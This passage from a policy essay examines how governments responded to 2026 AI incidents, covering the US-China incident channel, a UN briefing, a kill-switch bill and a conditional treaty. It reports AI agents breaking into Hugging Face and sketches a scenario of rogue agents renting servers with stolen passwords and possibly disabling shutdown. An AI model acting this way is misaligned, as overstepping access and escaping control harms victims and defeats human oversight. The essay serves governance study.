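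The cargo ship incident may have come closest to getting people killed, but it meets only the definition that includes near misses. No one lost control of an AI system, since the chatbot produced a false report and people decided what to do with it. An alarm triggered only by AI agents escaping human control would not have gone off.

The September agreement between the United States and China refers simply to AI "incidents". Both governments would have to decide which of these events to tell each other about.

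### The Security Council meets

France used its September presidency of the Security Council to call a meeting on frontier AI, which its foreign minister chaired on 23 September. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control.

The Council deals with threats to international peace and security, so France had to explain why AI belonged there. It argued that AI makes it easier to obtain dual-use expertise, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. This argument depends more on people misusing AI than on agents acting by themselves. It fits more easily into the Council's existing work because governments already treat the spread of biological and chemical weapons as a threat to peace.

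BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to the market. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had rejected global governance in Delhi seven months earlier, and the summer's incidents did not change his mind.

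Four people from outside government proposed more specific measures, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports:

- Yoshua Bengio, the UN Panel's co-chair, wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, quick and accurate reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing newly discovered threats. He also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe.
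- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed common tests, ways for states to verify each other's commitments, and notification of incidents that matter for global security.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

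All four wanted people outside a company to learn more about what its systems had done. Delangue's proposal would probably have helped most in July, because the traces would have shown a victim how the attack worked. None of the four proposals, as Xinhua reports them, includes a body that could order a system to stop.

Delangue also called for wider use of open-source AI, to spread capabilities beyond a few companies and countries. That would help defenders who cannot afford the leading companies' models, but it would put more models beyond the reach of an emergency stop. He warned against letting science-fiction imagery drive decisions about AI, even though his company had been the victim in July.

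The meeting was a briefing, in which Council members listen to speakers and state their positions. The Council can order action only by adopting a resolution, which either the United States or China could veto. But interest in AI had grown considerably elsewhere at the UN. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that month's General Assembly debate, up from five speeches four years earlier.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

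The United States and China had already begun to discuss AI on their own. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led trade talks in New York the weekend before the Council met. China's commerce ministry called their conversation the first dialogue on AI as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn's report *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

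Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington began on the day of the Council meeting. When the visit ended, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue, with another exchange due by the end of November, and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

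The American and Chinese announcements use different words for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as referring to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text uses "AI" in both places. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not the researchers' use of the term, so an American "SI incident" could involve an ordinary chatbot. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a White House statement that both sides had agreed to use the new term, although the Chinese government did not use it in its announcement.

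The difference in names is probably harmless, but the missing threshold is a bigger problem. Berkowitz points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. According to the commentary in Huxiu, the channel was still a concept in late September, and it was unsettled who decides that an incident seriously threatens national security and whether one side can set the reporting threshold alone. China wanted the rules to be reciprocal. If the United States alone decided what counted, it could demand reports about Chinese models and stay silent about OpenAI's agents.

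Governments need a threshold for reporting because there are so many incidents. The same commentary cites CLTR, a British organisation, which counted 306 cases of AI systems acting out of control in July 2026, or about ten a day. Officials would soon stop reading the messages if each government reported every case. If each reported only the cases it considered serious, the other would have to trust its judgement.

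Each government also has reasons to stay silent. Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). But a government that sent a warning would reveal to a rival that one of its own leading companies had made a mistake, and perhaps what that company's unreleased models could do. A government would be most willing to send one if it feared that the other side would otherwise mistake the incident for an attack.

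If a Chinese company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into an American hospital's computers, American investigators might trace the attack to China and suspect the Chinese army. Beijing could use the channel to tell Washington that the agents were out of control, with enough technical detail to check the claim. That could prevent retaliation, although it would not stop the agents.

That use requires people who know each other and have practised. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. If the same two senior officials handle both AI and tariffs, a trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks, and an official skilled in tariff negotiations might not know what to ask about an escaped agent. Still, both officials have direct access to their presidents, which a technical committee might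 lack.

### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also gave a speech against AI regulation the same day. The two positions are compatible if by guardrails he meant a few narrow rules, but it is unclear what either country would have to do.

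Xi repeated his general call for cooperation on AI safety, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

The most specific result was the understanding about military AI. In an interview quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent gave two versions of it: that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" would begin without human involvement. The second version would allow a machine to fire on its own in a small engagement. Neither would have prevented the near miss with the cargo ship, because humans were involved at every stage and most of them believed the chatbot.

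It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. The Straits Times reported that Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the two presidents did discuss AI there. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the next round as scheduled for November. Abiri called the September agreement a good first step but noted that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the two governments' next discussion to cover what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system.

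Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. When Trump and Bessent described the Shenzhen meeting, neither gave a threshold for using the channel, said who would staff it or described a procedure. The governments may have agreed on some of this privately, and there are good reasons to keep a contact list secret. But a company that has lost control of its agents needs to know whom to call and what to report, so some of the procedure has to be public, or at least known to developers.

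Bessent presented American technological leadership as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the chip limits Washington had announced three days before the meeting would strain the improved relationship. The governments seem to have deliberately kept chip controls separate from AI incidents. According to Huxiu, the US trade representative said before the September talks that chip controls were not on the agenda. Separating the two issues made a narrow agreement possible, but it left the main physical means of limiting frontier AI out of the talks.

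### A pledge and a lawsuit

In the United States, AI companies made a "morally binding" White House pledge on 29 September. A moral obligation carries no legal penalty, and the pledge does not bind companies that never joined. It may still have an effect, because customers and employees can hold a company to its word. Consumer regulators have also sometimes treated a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, although they would have to show that it misled customers.

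Voluntary measures were also the only ones that reportedly slowed AI development. Amodei's precautionary slowdown and OpenAI's cutback, both in September, restrained the companies more than the governments' announcements did, but either company can reverse its decision at any time.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot".

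Unlike a summit, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, and a judgment against OpenAI could make every developer spend more on containing its agents. But it could also lead companies to write down less about their failures, which would make incidents harder to investigate. Lawsuits of this kind usually take years, and a court in California has no authority over a Chinese developer.

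### What can now watch, warn, decide or stop?

The table scores the main outcomes against the six parts of a failsafe arrangement. It counts only duties and powers that somebody could rely on in an emergency or enforce afterwards. "Partly" includes measures that governments have agreed to but may not have put into practice yet.

| Outcome | Watching | Trigger | Authority to decide | Action | Default | Return to normal |
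|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council meeting | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| US–China dialogue | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| US–China incident channel | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| "Minimum guardrails" | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Understanding on military AI | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Companies' pledge | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| California's lawsuit | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |

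The dialogue gets credit for watching because the two sides expect to exchange methods for testing models before release. The channel gets credit because governments could use it to share what they already know, though it would not help them discover anything new.

The military understanding is the only outcome with anything like a safe default, because a major operation does not begin unless a human approves it. But it covers only military operations, each country would apply it to its own forces, and no inspector would check compliance. A commander could also comply with it while approving every recommendation within seconds.

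No row in the table has a trigger, an action or a procedure for returning to normal. If OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face again, OpenAI would be responsible for noticing the attack and switching the agents off, as it was in July. American officials might tell China, but neither government has agreed to do anything in response to such a message.

### How to read the test

An encouraging reading of 2026 is that governments took modest steps because the harm was modest, and acted quickly. The United States and China announced their channel less than three months after the break-in. The 1963 hotline opened ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. Ten months from July 2026 is May 2027, so it is too early to call the AI channel late.

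The incidents were also weak tests by Chatham House's standard, under which a crisis is most useful when it hurts all the major powers alike. American agents carried out the best-documented attack against an American company, so Chinese leaders could regard it as an American problem.

The less encouraging reading is that the main powers do not change their positions after warnings in which nobody dies. The Trump administration opposed global governance of AI in February, September and November. After the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times. China called for cooperation before and after the incidents. Neither government accepted inspections, limits on its companies or a duty to stop any activity.

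Both readings assume that the incidents caused the steps that followed, which is hard to establish. The Huxiu commentary suggests that the cargo ship may have prompted the channel. CNN published its story on 18 September, the negotiators met on the 20th, and the agreement appeared on the 26th. Neither government has publicly connected the ship to the channel, and two days is very little time to come up with a diplomatic proposal. But a channel for preventing misunderstandings between two states makes at least as much sense as a response to the ship as to the break-in.

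Some of these steps might have happened anyway. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without a comparable incident to prompt them. That November, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi were already meeting regularly about trade in 2026. Negotiators preparing a summit look for agreements that require few concessions, and the incident channel was an obvious candidate.

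The timing makes it plausible that the incidents sped up easy measures for sharing information. There is much less evidence that they made either government more willing to accept restraint. A larger incident might do so, especially if it killed people in both countries, but the events of 2026 do not show that it would. It should be easier to tell whether the two governments will finish what they announced. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could name the channel's staff and agree on a reporting threshold without letting inspectors into any data centres.

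## What can be prepared before a worse incident?

Governments that refuse to create an international agency can still decide in advance what they would do in an AI emergency. Much of this work needs the consent of only one country or one company. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend many such preparations in their Chatham House paper. Other researchers have proposed a treaty whose main duty begins only when a danger appears.

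| Measure | What people do now | What waits for a trigger | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty drafted in advance | Negotiators settle the core and write optional modules | Signature, ratification and all duties | Nobody until signature, then each member |
| Red lines | Governments agree which AI risks are unacceptable | The response attached to each line | The governments that adopt them |
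| Crisis mandate for an AI security institute | Parliament passes the law and pays for staff | Emergency orders | One country |
| Back-channels | Officials and experts exchange contacts and rehearse | Warnings and joint investigations | The two or more sides involved |
| Company reporting | Companies staff a duty line and agree what to report | The reports and logs | Each company, or one parliament if reporting is compulsory |
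| Shutdown procedures | Companies build them and hold drills | The real shutdown | Each company, or its government |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Institutes test models, and members check each other | A pause in developing a dangerous model | At least the United States and China |

### Drafting the treaty first

Diplomats who start drafting a treaty during a crisis could spend the first week arguing about definitions. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend an "off-the-shelf" treaty, which governments would negotiate in calm periods and sign when they need it. Negotiators would agree on the core beforehand, including the treaty's purpose, main obligations, technical vocabulary and, in general terms, how to deal with a member that breaks it. Optional modules would cover particular industries or kinds of crisis.

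The core agreement could require members to warn each other, hand over logs and freeze a dangerous system's servers. Separate modules could cover banking, biological weapons and the armed forces. After an AI failure in the banks, governments could sign the core agreement and the banking module without first settling their disagreement over military AI. Banking regulators could then enforce the module with powers they already have.

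Some preparations don't need a treaty. The Financial Stability Board has arrangements for coordinating regulators in a crisis, and Chatham House suggests extending them to financial shocks caused by AI. The UN's technology office could write a similar procedure for AI incidents that cross borders.

Drafting is easy to accept because it commits governments to nothing, and they can leave enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty for later. Governments are most likely to fight over those clauses, so a draft without them would leave the hardest negotiation for the crisis. A draft can also go a long time before it is adopted, as the Kigali text on HFCs did.

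Governments could agree on red lines one at a time. A red line is a level or type of AI risk that they will not accept, and crossing it triggers a response they have already chosen. In September 2025, more than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts called for global red lines at the UN General Assembly. An obvious candidate is a model that can help design biological weapons, and the response might begin with a report to every member. Each red line also needs a test and a named tester, because governments could otherwise agree on the principle and still argue over whether a particular model had crossed it.

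### Mandates, contacts and drills

Wilkinson and colleagues want each country to pass a law that takes effect under written conditions. It would let officials demand data quickly, restrict a system temporarily and call in their foreign counterparts. Courts would limit these powers, and the government would have to be open about how it used them.

A Democrat and a Republican in the US Congress proposed a law of this kind days after OpenAI disclosed the July break-in. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to report incidents, preserve forensic records, and keep the means to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. After consulting two other senior officials, the Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown of any system judged capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*.

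The bill's trigger is broad. It gives the department power to intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). An agent that deleted a customer's files by mistake might qualify, so the power would be limited mainly by an official's opinion about catastrophic harm. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but did not endorse the bill, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*.

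By December, Congress was considering three broader bills, one of them still a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement would help with dangers that testers find before release, but officials would still need a way to stop a model that became dangerous afterward.

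Companies would have to supply most of the warnings. Wilkinson and colleagues ask them to open emergency lines to governments, and would extend this to energy and telecommunications companies, which an AI failure could also disrupt. Competitors reluctant to share details could send anonymised reports that still reveal a pattern. Outsiders could watch for unusual behaviour in AI systems through their public interfaces, much as financial regulators watch markets before they inspect a firm's books.

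A company's own trigger also depends on the people who assess whether it has been met. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, its most dangerous rating, in one of its AI systems. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a later Financial Times report that the company had dismantled the team that assessed whether models met such thresholds. Outside auditors could reduce the dependence on a single team. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire some.

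Wilkinson and colleagues also want teams of technical experts who can work across borders within hours, as the WHO's teams do in disease outbreaks. They would base the teams in the existing network of AI security institutes and start with allies that already share intelligence. Starting with allies makes it easier to share secrets but leaves out China. Scientists from China and the United States have met through the International Dialogues on AI Safety since 2023, and those contacts could supplement the new incident channel between the two governments.

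To stop a system, the paper recommends kill switches and circuit breakers. A circuit breaker trips when a model is about to produce a certain kind of output, such as the solution to a problem that had been holding back a biological attack. Engineers can test a circuit breaker every day without inconveniencing anyone, but a kill switch needs planned drills like those Miotti and ControlAI propose. Wilkinson and colleagues direct this advice to companies because they think globally binding rules on such systems are "decades away at best".

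### The conditional AI safety treaty

Otto Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit based in the Netherlands. In November 2024 he proposed a treaty under which countries would halt unsafe AI training once it came too close to loss of control. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, which he wrote with Rebecca Scholefield and Samuel Martin in 2025, sets out how it would work:

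1. AI security institutes choose a compute threshold and revise it as needed. The earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.
2. Developers above the threshold let the institutes test their models during training, with access to the models' inner workings. Accredited private auditors check each developer's security and management.
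3. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, through loss of control, another malfunction or deliberate misuse, governments make its developer pause.
4. Members check each other's compliance through customs and financial records, power use and inspections.

The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it would not exempt a joint international laboratory like MAGIC. The pause applies to development, so governments would need another power to stop a finished model already in use.

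The agreement's main attraction is that governments can sign it without first agreeing on the danger. A sceptical government can join because it thinks the institutes will never order a pause, and a worried one can join because it thinks they will. But both must accept testing and inspections from the start, which the United States and China have so far resisted.

The weakest point is the judgement that sets off the pause. It might be that only the institute in a developer's own country gets deep enough access to test the developer's most sensitive models. American officials would then judge American models and Chinese officials Chinese ones, and each would have to trust the other's results. London Futurists' *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* raises the same difficulty, noting that members would be strongly tempted to cheat for commercial or military gain and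 that others might find the cheating hard to detect.

Even honest testers could disagree. The UK institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model that fails a hard biology test probably can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but a model that passes may still be little use to a beginner. He suggests a randomised trial in which volunteers attempt a harmless version of the task, some with the model's help and some without. A large difference between the groups would be hard for a sceptical government to dismiss, but the trial could take months while training continued.

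Others would make the developer prove that its model is safe. Barten's original proposal gave a 0.002% annual risk of losing control, or one in 50,000, as an example of an acceptable level. Establishing with 95% confidence that the risk is that low by watching a model run would take about 150,000 years of trouble-free operation. Running 150,000 copies for one year would not be equivalent, because copies share the same flaws. Nuclear engineers calculate such small risks from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for the ways an AI system might escape control.

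The treaty therefore needs a rule for cases in which the testers cannot tell whether a model is too dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues write that institutes should be convinced a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which would stop a model in such a case. But they require a pause only if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk, which would let the same model continue. With today's tests, institutes would probably be unable to decide many of the hardest cases.

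The proposal also has no voting rule. Suppose two institutes test every model independently, and each identifies a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time. If either can order a pause, they stop 96% of dangerous models but also 19% of safe ones. If both must agree, they stop only 1% of safe models but only 64% of dangerous ones. Under the first rule, a country could halt its rival's companies on a pretext, while under the second it could protect its own by withholding agreement. As a compromise, either institute could order a short pause while a third country's institute repeated the test.

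A trigger may also miss a danger that has no clear starting point. Fortunato (2026) argues in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* that control could erode gradually as people hand one task after another to AI agents, each time for a good reason. He also objects to testing models one at a time. No single model explains what OpenAI's agents did together in July. He compares such testing to bank regulation before the 2008 crisis, when regulators examined individual banks but neglected the financial system as a whole. Testing groups of agents would help, and so would reviews on fixed dates, whether or not anyone had raised an alarm.

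### Starting before everyone has joined

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, countries can agree to follow all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, which is called provisional application. The 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents let a country do this from the day it signed. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade never formally entered into force, but governments applied it provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

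For AI, governments could provisionally apply the less burdensome duties at once, namely to report incidents, preserve logs and answer the phone. The duty to halt training would take effect only once both the United States and China had ratified, so neither country would have to restrain its companies before the other did.

Provisional application is weaker than ratification because a country can usually end it by telling the others that it does not intend to join. Governments also cannot use it to gain powers they do not have under their own laws. An American president could probably use existing law to share warnings, but might need Congress to pass a new law before ordering a data centre to shut down.

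A treaty can have serious consequences even when a country applies it only provisionally. In 2014, arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos under an energy treaty that Russia had applied provisionally but never ratified. Governments that remember the case may want provisional duties to be few and precise.

Willing countries could also form a coalition instead of waiting for everyone. Chesterman and Hall would start their International AI Agency this way. They think that waiting for unanimity "would mean paralysis".

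Wilkinson and colleagues see several ways middle powers could help in a crisis. Some can offer neutral places to negotiate, and some control important parts of the supply chain. They could also set up regional crisis centres and share forensic laboratories with countries that cannot afford their own. A coalition could practise all this among its members and freeze servers on its own territory, but it would have no authority over a developer in California or Beijing.

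### Seventy-two hours

In the invented Saturday-night case, the developer is in country A, most of the data centres are in country B, and the bank that notices the rogue agents is in country C. The agents have rented 100 servers when the bank notices them at 10 p.m. on Saturday, and the number of servers doubles every twelve hours until somebody stops them. Some agents are using passwords copied from other customers, so the developer cannot easily identify them all.

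Without preparation, the three days might go like this:

- Hour 0: The bank's night engineer finds 100 servers that nobody ordered. She cancels the bank's passwords and writes to the developer's customer support address.
- Hour 4: She calls the national AI security institute, which is closed until Monday.
- Hour 12: The agents have 200 servers. A support worker at the developer reads her message and assumes that a hacker has robbed the bank.
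- Hour 24: Customers in two more countries complain, and the developer's engineers recognise the pattern. The only stop they have would cut off every customer, and the company's executives refuse to use it. Its lawyers will not give the logs to a foreign government without a court order.
- Hour 36: It is Monday morning, and the agents have 800 servers. Officials in C ask the data centres in B to disconnect them. The data centres reply that somebody is paying the bills.
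- Hour 48: The agents have 1,600 servers. Newspapers report a foreign attack on C's banks, and officials in B suspect that C is using the story as an excuse to search B's data centres.
- Hour 60: The agents have 3,200 servers. The government of A orders the developer to shut the model down everywhere, which stops the agents and also several hospitals' systems.
- Hour 72: Engineers have wiped many of the servers to get them working again, destroying evidence. The three governments publish conflicting accounts.

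Now suppose that A, B and C are provisionally applying a small incident agreement, and that the developer has rehearsed a partial shutdown:

- Hour 0: The engineer calls the developer's duty line. A duty officer at C's institute gets the same report.
- Hour 1: The developer finds the pattern among customers in three countries, which meets the agreement's written trigger. It saves the logs and suspends the agents it can identify.
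- Hour 2: Duty officers from the three institutes, who practised together in the spring, read the logs on a joint call.
- Hour 4: They ask B to freeze the rented servers. B's minister suspects a trick by C's intelligence service and will not decide.
- Hour 6: Nobody has ordered otherwise, so B's data centres freeze the servers by default. There are at most about 140.
- Hour 12: Hospitals are using a restricted version of the model. Investigators find ten more servers in country D, which has not joined the agreement and has no duty officer.
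- Hour 24: A, B and C announce together that the cause was an accident and not an attack.
- Hour 36: Officials in D return to work and disconnect the servers there, which now number 40.
- Hour 48: A games company shows that the freeze caught some of its servers by mistake. It gets them back and claims compensation.
- Hour 72: An independent reviewer lets the developer restart the agents for low-risk customers.

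Most of the improvement comes from a staffed phone line, saved logs and a rehearsed partial shutdown, none of which needs a treaty. The freeze in B, by contrast, relies on a promise to other countries, which B's minister would probably have refused to make on the night of the incident.

The outcome also depends on how fast the agents spread. If the number of servers doubled every hour, the agents could have 6,400 before the six-hour default took effect, twice as many as at the worst point in the unprepared version. A default for agents that spread this fast would have to take effect within minutes, leaving almost no time to check for a false alarm.

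### Should anyone plan around a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues expect that an AI crisis would produce new rules whether or not anyone was ready. They think preparation largely determines whether those rules are fair and lasting. They cite COVID-19 as a warning because governments improvised separately and argued about blame.

Chesterman and Hall reply that if governments wait for the first AI crisis before building serious institutions, "we will already have failed". They also worry that public concern may fade if nobody uses it. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to ban superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

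Miotti's side has won more support from legislators than from governments. More than 70 members of the British Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence, and the government answered that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Wilkinson and colleagues could cite that answer as evidence that an early ban is out of reach for now. Miotti could reply that governments often reject a proposal several times before adopting it, and that expecting a crisis to create the necessary support gives ministers an excuse to do nothing.

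The two positions partly overlap. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to begin drafting and training now, and a campaign for a ban also needs a treaty text. The positions differ on whether governments should put political effort into binding limits before a crisis. Preparing for a crisis doesn't interfere with campaigning for those limits, unless ministers treat the preparations as a substitute for them.

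Critics of heavy regulation worry that frightened legislators will ban too much. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects to a US bill because AI systems already in use have the traits it would prohibit, even by its sponsors' own account. Emergency laws can also outlast the emergency. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government later used it to justify collecting the phone records of millions of Americans, until a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not allow this. Congress had set expiry dates for many of the act's new powers but renewed most of them.

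Drafting laws calmly and in public addresses the fear of panicked lawmaking well, because lawyers and opponents can find the worst clauses before anyone votes. It does less to stop a government from abusing a ready-made emergency power. The limits that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend would have to be in the draft from the start, before any government has a particular opponent in mind.

The hardest objection for Chatham House is that the first disaster might be too fast or too final to learn from. Chesterman can cite this as a reason to act early, as can Hall and Miotti. Wilkinson and colleagues can reply that some of their measures would work during the first disaster. A tested shutdown procedure might contain it, and a call between experts might stop a government from mistaking it for an attack. Both would depend on the AI system being slow enough to catch and unable to disable the shutdown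 mechanism.
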